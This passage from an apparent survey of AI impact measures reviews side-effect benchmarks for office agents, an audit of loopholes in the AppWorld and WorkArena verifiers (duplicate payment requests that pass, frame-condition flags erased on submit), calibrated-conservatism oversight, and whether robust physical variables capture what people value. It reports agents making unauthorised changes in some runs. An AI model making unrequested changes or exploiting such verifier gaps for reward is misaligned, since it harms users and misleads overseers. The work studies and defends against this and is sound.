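The learned number beat the random sum in every task, so the compression kept some useful information. Counting changed cells did well when nothing in the world changed on its own, partly because the side-effect score was itself based on changed cells. But when yellow cells kept appearing whatever the agent did, an agent penalised by this count wandered erratically and usually got no reward. Penalising every change to the microstate has the same problem on a larger scale.

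Compressing the picture into 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one kept more detail but usually increased side effects, apparently because the resulting goals were harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also gave disappointing results, although an earlier grid world had needed about five. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because destroying a pattern, like breaking expensive equipment, affects many goals at once. The method may still miss damage that leaves the agent's other options intact.

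### Unrequested changes in office software

Language-model agents now send emails, edit records and request payments. In a simulated office, a tester can compare all the stored data before and after a task. A correct run must make the requested change and leave everything else alone. Computer scientists call these requirements the postcondition and the frame condition.

Agents sometimes break the frame condition. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that contained traps. For example, a user asks the agent to forward an email when two emails fit the description. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% to 25.9% across models. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% still included unauthorised changes, or 4.1% when the ambiguous tasks are excluded.

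Such changes may be much rarer in tasks without traps. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) counted them in tasks that asked only for information, so any change was unrequested. An agent that typed its own commands made changes in 9 of 465 tasks, and one with a fixed set of tools did so in 2 of 466. These counts come from records of the agents' requests, not from comparing the stored data.

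Checking only the requested fields can miss nearly all of the damage. On one task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused damage in 20 runs. The benchmark's own check scored 18 of these runs as successes, because the agents had changed fields that the goal didn't mention, such as a description or an implementation plan. Comparing the whole database revealed these changes.

### The AppWorld and WorkArena audit

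*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines two benchmarks that researchers use to grade and train agents. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses ServiceNow, a platform for business records. Both have verifiers, programs that decide whether a run succeeded.

Abrich edited correct solutions by hand. Some edits left out or spoiled part of the work, and others added a change nobody had requested. The audit defines a run's effect as its changes to stored records, ignoring fields such as ids and timestamps that have no meaning for the task. To confirm the unrequested changes, a separate check counted the writes to each table in AppWorld and compared the requested fields and the extra field in WorkArena.

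One AppWorld task is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich's edited version sent the last one twice, and the verifier passed it. The verifier checked that earlier requests were intact and matched the new ones to the expected amounts by recipient, but it did not count them. In another task, adding the same song to a queue twice also passed, because the verifier compared the songs as sets, which ignore repeats. Each task has three variants, and the verifiers passed the duplicate in all six.

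Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, and 39 of the edited runs passed. But in 33 of the 39, the repetition added no further write, as when an agent likes a song it has already liked, so those passes don't count as errors in the audit.

Abrich fixed the two tests by adding one line to each that checks the number of new records. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct solutions. They also passed 13 earlier runs by real agents, as the original tests had. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither version of the test detected.

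WorkArena's form pages include a script meant to enforce the frame condition. It sets a flag if an agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs that had filled in an unrequested field. Abrich had scheduled 84 such tests, but 48 gave no usable result for technical reasons. The 36 runs cover 12 fields on two of the four forms.

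Checking after every field entry helped, but the result depended on the order in which the agent filled the fields:

| When the agent filled the extra field | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | rejected |
| Last, from a drop-down menu | 4 | rejected |
| Last, in a text field or a link to another record | 8 | passed |

The likely reason is that a drop-down menu registers a change immediately, while a text field registers it only when the user leaves the field. If the text field comes last, the user leaves it by clicking "submit", and the new page erases the flag. A modified verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

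Both benchmarks were much better at catching missing or incorrect work. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs with such edits, and in the other nine the edit changed nothing because the omitted field already contained the right value. Abrich warns that this contrast partly reflects where he looked, since he wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code. For the same reason, the counts don't show how often agents make these mistakes or how often verifiers miss them. He also runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, though he has published the code and evidence.

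Agents sometimes repeat a payment request without prompting. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request created the same one twice. All 29 failed the tests, so none received undeserved credit. But three training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner payments, and their formulas would give full reward for a duplicate request. Abrich didn't train an agent, so it isn't known whether training would make duplicates more common.

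### Checking the whole database

A more general fix is to fail the agent for any change that isn't on a list of allowed changes. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks in working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its program records every table before and after a run. Each difference must either match a change the task requires or affect only fields on an "ignore" list, such as the time of the last update. Otherwise the agent scores zero for the task, however much of the work it did correctly.

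Nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100. These scores reflect both unfinished work and unrequested changes, so they don't measure side effects separately.

Abrich suggests replacing separate tests with a similar comparison, and notes that training could include it through side-effect penalties from AI safety. He sees one difficulty in fields that vary for legitimate reasons and another in tasks that have more than one correct result.

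### Calibrated conservatism

Another recent approach doesn't need a list of fields. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) generalises attainable utility preservation by replacing its auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, which could be smaller AI models or simple rules. The penalty, Δ, has the same form as before, adding up the differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a cautious default action.

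The system chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the main agent's own rating. Unlike in the earlier method, the weight λ isn't fixed. After each step, someone observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the system updates λ:

λ₍t+1₎ = λ₍t₎ + η(ℓ₍t₎ − α)

Here α is the loss rate the designers are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and slightly less cautious after a harmless one.

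Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always takes the default action. The default causes no loss, so λ falls whenever it is above λ̄ and can never get more than one adjustment beyond it. Since losses above the target rate push λ up, this limits their total. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, for example, the average can exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 steps.

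The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the default is harmless, that every other action receives some penalty, and that someone observes the loss after each step. The guarantee holds even if the overseers aren't good at recognising harm, so it isn't evidence that their scores measure the right features.

In one of their experiments, an agent wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch for each of 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. The researchers arranged for about half of the thorough patches to contain a hidden flaw. A weaker model was shown each patch with four random files from the project and scored it ten times.

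For comparison, the last column of the table shows how many issues one would expect to solve by ignoring the reviewers and choosing at random between the minimal and thorough patches. The odds are set to give the same proportion of flawed patches.

| Target for flawed patches | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
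| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, as the theorem predicts. But it beat random choice by only one or two issues out of 300, so the reviewers' scores seem to have contributed little. Most of the control came from feedback after each choice on whether the patch was flawed, which the researchers knew because they had arranged the flaws themselves.

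They also tested the method on text adventure games, with five overseers that scored harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, a target of 10% reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. The researchers chose these features because they were ethically important, and used another model's judgements of what counts as a violation as the loss.

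One test directly compared an adjustable penalty weight with a fixed one in a grid world where wildlife abundance changes with the seasons. Each of the eight species had its own auxiliary goal. At about the same rate of harm, the agent scored 70 points with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average isn't well suited to preventing very rare catastrophes.

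### From databases to the open world

The strictest of these checks work because a database has a definite list of fields, all of which a program can compare. In a sealed test environment, almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is a good baseline and few fields need to be ignored.

The physical world has no such list, and most of its microstate changes constantly whether or not an agent acts. Designers would have to ignore nearly all of it, so in practice they would need to list what to check instead.

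Even the list of fields in a database is a coarse-graining that somebody chose. Pysklo and colleagues treat internal effects such as notifications as irrelevant to their evaluation, but a coworker may learn of a duplicate payment request from a notification. The fields also record little about consequences outside the software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether an unauthorised change is visible to outsiders, but not how much harm the change does.

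None of these experiments used tests of conservation, slowness, relevance under renormalization or closure to choose its features. The closest was the learned number in SafeLife, which came from a general compression method. But the game's designers had already divided the world into cells and given each kind of cell a colour.

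## Would robust variables be the right ones for an AI to leave unchanged?

A designer could build an impact measure that penalises an AI only for changing robust variables, meaning conserved quantities, slow modes or closed variables. This would work only if those variables covered what people want protected and stayed robust while an agent acted on the system. Most of the theory of robustness, however, describes systems that nobody is interfering with.

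### Do they cover what people care about?

Conserved quantities are the worst choice. No agent inside a closed system can change its total energy, so a penalty on changes to the total would always be zero. If an AI burned down a library, the energy released by the paper would become heat and light, and the total would stay the same. An agent can change only local amounts, such as the energy inside the library, and these are a poor guide to harm. Bringing a litre of water to the boil takes about 335,000 joules and a pistol bullet carries about 500, so a penalty on local energy would be hundreds of times larger for boiling the water than for shooting someone.

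Slow variables can at least change, but ranking them by slowness puts the wrong ones at the top. Io's rotation will hardly change in a million years, and it matters to almost nobody. A human life lasts decades, much less time than mountains, craters or nuclear waste. If designers kept only the thousand slowest variables, none of them would describe people.

Lives and species also persist differently from conserved quantities. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, points out that something may remain common because it reproduces quickly, because it survives well, or because some other process keeps recreating it. The number of elephants isn't conserved, and hardly any elephant lives past 70, but the species continues because elephants reproduce.

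Persistence also doesn't show that something is worth keeping. Malaria, for example, has persisted for thousands of years. Lindner and colleagues explain that impact measures generally assume people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes are probably bad. This assumption is reasonable for a vase on a table but not for malaria.

Closed variables can leave out individuals. For example, the numbers of refugees in each camp can follow a law that depends only on those numbers. If an AI sent a child to the wrong camp and a stranger to the child's camp, the numbers would stay the same. Renormalization removes such differences because it keeps only what matters at large distances.

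### Lasting harm leaves a lasting trace

The best argument for tracking slow variables is that lasting harm has to change something that lasts. Suppose an AI's action today affects people in fifty years. At every moment in between, the world must differ from how it would have been without the action, or the effect could never reach them. The difference may pass through one long-lived object or a series of short-lived ones, like copies of a manuscript, but something about the series has to persist.

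In the two-well chain, moving the particle from state 1 to state 2, which are in the same well, changes its chance of being in that well ten steps later by about one percentage point. Moving it from state 2 to state 3, which is in the other well, changes that chance by 89 points. In general, an action's effect on later probabilities is a sum of contributions from the modes, each shrinking at its own rate. If the action leaves all the slow modes unchanged, its effect soon fades.

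Small effects also accumulate in slow variables. Suppose several AI systems together release one unit of a pollutant a day. The amount in the environment will stay at about one unit if the pollutant's decay time is one day, but will climb towards 3,650 units if it is ten years. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact, and slow variables are a good place to look for that impact.

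So slow variables may be necessary for detecting lasting harm, but they aren't sufficient. A grave and a statue both last for centuries, so we can't tell from durability alone which one marks a loss. The list of slow variables would also have to be complete. The Ehrenfest model with 40 molecules has 40 equally slow positions, one for each molecule, and a city would have far more slow variables.

The argument also doesn't cover harm that leaves no lasting trace. If someone had tortured Armstrong and Levinstein's forgotten Londoner for a week in 1850, we might find no sign of it today, but it would still have been a terrible thing to do.

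### What if the agent changes the rules?

An agent can set a system's state, or it can change the rule by which the state evolves. Strong lumpability covers only changes to the state. In the even chain, the label A has the same future whether someone puts the particle in state 1 or state 2. But if someone doubles the chance of moving from state 2 to state 3, from 0.2 to 0.4, the even chain becomes the uneven one and the label is no longer closed. Rosas and colleagues say that causal states support conclusions about interventions only if the interventions respect the system's transition probabilities.

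In the Ehrenfest model with 40 molecules and q = 1/2, suppose an agent controls a door between the chambers and 20 molecules are on the left. The table shows the chances that this number will rise or fall at the next step.

| What the agent does | Rises | Falls | Is the count closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| Blocks every move to the right | 0.25 | 0 | yes, but with a new law |
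| Lets molecules 1–20 move only left and 21–40 only right | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | no |

If the agent blocks every move to the right, there will be about 38 molecules on the left after 200 steps, on average, instead of 20. If it sorts them by number, the count no longer determines the odds of its own next value. When molecules 1–20 are all on the left, nothing can move and the count stays at 20 forever. When they are all on the right, the count changes half the time. (Neither kind of sorting breaks the second law of thermodynamics, because operating the door produces at least as much entropy elsewhere.)

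Pressure and temperature are dependable for us partly because we can't sort molecules one by one. A variable that is robust to human actions may not be robust to those of an AI that can act on much smaller parts of a system, such as individual genes, bank accounts or voters.

One response is to require closure for every action. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, do this for simulated worlds that could be used to test an AI before its release. They merge two states only if, for every action the agent could take next, both states give the same probabilities for the outcomes of interest and for moving into each group of merged states. This amounts to applying the lumpability test separately to each action.

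They also describe the ε-transducer, which extends the ε-machine to systems that an agent can influence. It groups histories that give the same forecasts under every sequence of future actions. They prove it is the smallest model that can predict the outcomes using only information from the past.

How small that is depends on what the agent can do. If the outcome of interest in the Ehrenfest model is the total count, the number of groups is as follows:

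- An agent that can only leave the door open or block one direction needs 41 groups, one for each value of the count.
- If it can also sort molecules 1–20 from the others, it needs 441, because each set now needs its own count.
- If it can open the door for any single molecule it chooses, no two microstates can be merged, which leaves about a trillion groups.

An impact measure based on this kind of closure would therefore have to become more detailed as the AI gained finer control, and in the last case it would involve no coarse-graining at all.

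### Variables defined by interventions

Causal abstraction asks for less, because the coarse and detailed models have to match only for a stated set of interventions.

In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) looked for an approximate match in a simulated epidemic. Each cell of a grid is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered, and infected people can infect their four neighbours. The macrovariables are the numbers of people in each condition. A lockdown stops all new infections for a few steps. The researchers trained three kinds of simple model to predict these numbers, with and without lockdowns in the training data. The table shows the models' squared errors on a common scale.

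| Model | Tests including lockdowns: trained with them | Trained without them | Tests without lockdowns: trained with them | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.5 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Standard epidemic equations | 8.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| Both combined | 3.4 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The macrovariables were the same throughout, but a law learned from data without lockdowns was badly wrong when one occurred. In one run, the combined model trained on such data predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.

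Dyer and colleagues measure a coarse model's error by averaging over the interventions that someone might want to make. This suits a government comparing a few policies, but it is a weaker safeguard against an AI, which might choose the intervention for which the coarse model is most wrong. Earlier work on causal abstraction used the worst-case error instead of the average.

Causal feature learning goes further and uses interventions to find the macrovariables. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, group two detailed causes, x₁ and x₂, together if setting either one gives the same probabilities for every effect y:

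P(y | set x₁) = P(y | set x₂)

Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease. It combines two kinds of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. The corresponding test for effects merges two of them if they are equally likely whatever the cause.

They applied a version of the method to 36 years of wind and sea-temperature maps of the equatorial Pacific and had it sort each kind of map into four groups. Two of the temperature groups matched El Niño and La Niña, the region's warm and cold phases. About 75% of the weeks in one group and 85% in the other met the usual temperature thresholds, although the algorithm had no information about when these events occurred. Clustering the temperature maps by similarity alone did worse, even with many more groups.

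This is impressive evidence that a method can find a meaningful macrovariable without being told what to look for. It is weaker evidence about causes, because nobody experimentally changed the winds. Chalupka and colleagues proved that in systems without feedback, groups based on observation almost always preserve the causal distinctions, so experiments are needed only to decide which groups to merge. But in the Pacific, the winds and the sea temperatures affect each other, so the proof does not cover this case.

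Even with perfect experiments, causal feature learning can merge outcomes that people want to keep apart. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, give an invented example about smoking and age at death. Dying before 50 and dying after 90 each have a probability of 2.6% for Marlboro smokers, 2.4% for smokers of other brands and 0.1% for non-smokers. Because the two outcomes are equally likely within each group, the method treats them as one.

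Kinney and Watson's solution is to add a utility, a number for how good each combination of action and outcome is. They then merge two outcomes only if both are equally good whatever the action. They reanalysed the Pacific data for an imaginary agent with a strong preference for water at 26°C. Only one wind pattern still stood out, an extreme version of the one associated with El Niño.

They consider the objection that the results of such a method only reflect the interests someone has put into it, and they reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. That may be a good answer for science, but the objection is more serious for an impact measure, because designers who could write down how good every outcome is would have much less need for such a measure. The method also divides actions into only two groups, those that are best for the agent and all the rest, so it can treat a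 slightly wasteful action and a disastrous one as the same.

### Harm that moves off the list

If a list leaves something out, an AI can make that thing worse in order to do its job. For example, the chemical plant reduces the mass of its waste by making the waste more toxic. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which people value several attributes of the world, and improving one eventually means giving up some of another. The paper proves that if the AI's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the AI could still gain by giving up a little more of it.

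Their theorem is about an AI that maximises the attributes on its list, but a penalty for changing them can have a similar result. One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose all four start at 5 and none can fall below 0. The AI maximises revenue, while a strict penalty keeps the attributes on its list at 5.

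| Attributes on the list | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Quality | 8.7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Quality and diversity | 7.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Quality, diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each variable added to the list makes people better off overall, so an incomplete penalty is better than none. But well-being falls to zero until someone adds it to the list.

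Even a goal that includes everything people value can be dangerous if it gets something wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, find conditions under which a goal that depends on every attribute still leads a sufficiently powerful AI to the worst outcome. In a simpler example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible combinations of settings. It agrees with people about the value of three combinations, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which crashes two trains. The example shows that such a goal can pass a test that requires 75% agreement, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how hard an AI optimises, and not rely only on training it before release.

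A list of variables can also become incomplete after people have written it. In 1950 nobody would have listed the number of dead satellites in orbit, because there weren't any. Now there are thousands of pieces of debris, some of which will stay up for centuries and could destroy working satellites. Similarly, if someone invents a vaccine for the simulated epidemic, forecasters will need to know how many people have been vaccinated, as well as how many are susceptible, infected and recovered. A capable AI might create new variables of this kind faster than people could list them.

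### Naming outcomes and finding what they depend on

Theories of robustness can't determine what people should care about, but they can help people find out what those things depend on. People could therefore name the outcomes they want to protect, then use the system's dynamics to find which other variables are needed to predict them. Shalizi and Moore's refinement of an observer's variables works this way. Dyer and colleagues also let people choose the main variables, because policymakers usually know which totals they care about, such as the unemployment rate.

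Suppose people who live beside a lake want to protect its fish. The number of fish today isn't enough to predict the number in ten years, which also depends on the oxygen in the water and the phosphorus in the mud. The phosphorus can feed blooms of algae for decades, and the algae use up oxygen when they rot. Few people care about phosphorus in mud for its own sake, but if an AI lets fertiliser run into the lake, the phosphorus will rise long before the fish start to die. Under the mixed approach, phosphorus would be on the list and the rotation of Io would not, although both change slowly.

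This also weakens the objection to Kinney and Watson's method. The residents have to name the fish, but they don't have to know about the phosphorus, so they can learn something new from the dynamics. To allow for the AI's actions, the model would have to predict the fish under everything the AI might do, as an ε-transducer does. If the AI had very fine control, the list of variables could again become enormous.

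Designers would also have to decide whether to penalise changes in the extra variables or only in the outcomes. A penalty on any change in phosphorus would discourage the AI from removing it, even though removing it would help the fish. Lindner and colleagues raise a similar problem with the chemical plant, where a penalty could stop the AI from capturing carbon dioxide even if doing so cost nothing. A penalty that applies only to the predicted number of fish is no better than the AI's forecast.

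People may not be able to check that forecast if they can't understand the variables it uses. *AI in a vat* describes a way to make some models smaller by allowing negative "probabilities", but the resulting models' states are very hard to interpret.

The hardest part is still naming the outcomes to protect. Protecting one often protects others. For example, keeping phosphorus out of the lake is good for swimmers as well as fish. But an AI could also save the fish by pumping oxygen into the water and fencing off the shore, which would be bad for swimmers, and it would receive no penalty for this if nobody had listed swimming as an outcome.

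Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a broader way to represent what people value, using a large set of possible goals, wide enough to include something close to people's real ones. They would check that switching on the AI makes little expected difference to any of those goals. One of their ideas is to have an AI choose the set, but people would then have to trust that AI to understand what they value.

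Another option is to let people correct the list as they go. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can do better if they keep updating the AI's goal. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could prompt the AI to ask its designers for feedback, rather than just count against the action. An AI couldn't ask about every change, but how long a change would last could help it decide which ones to ask about. A fence that will stand for thirty years is worth asking about, even if nobody has mentioned swimming, but footprints that the next rain will wash away usually aren't.
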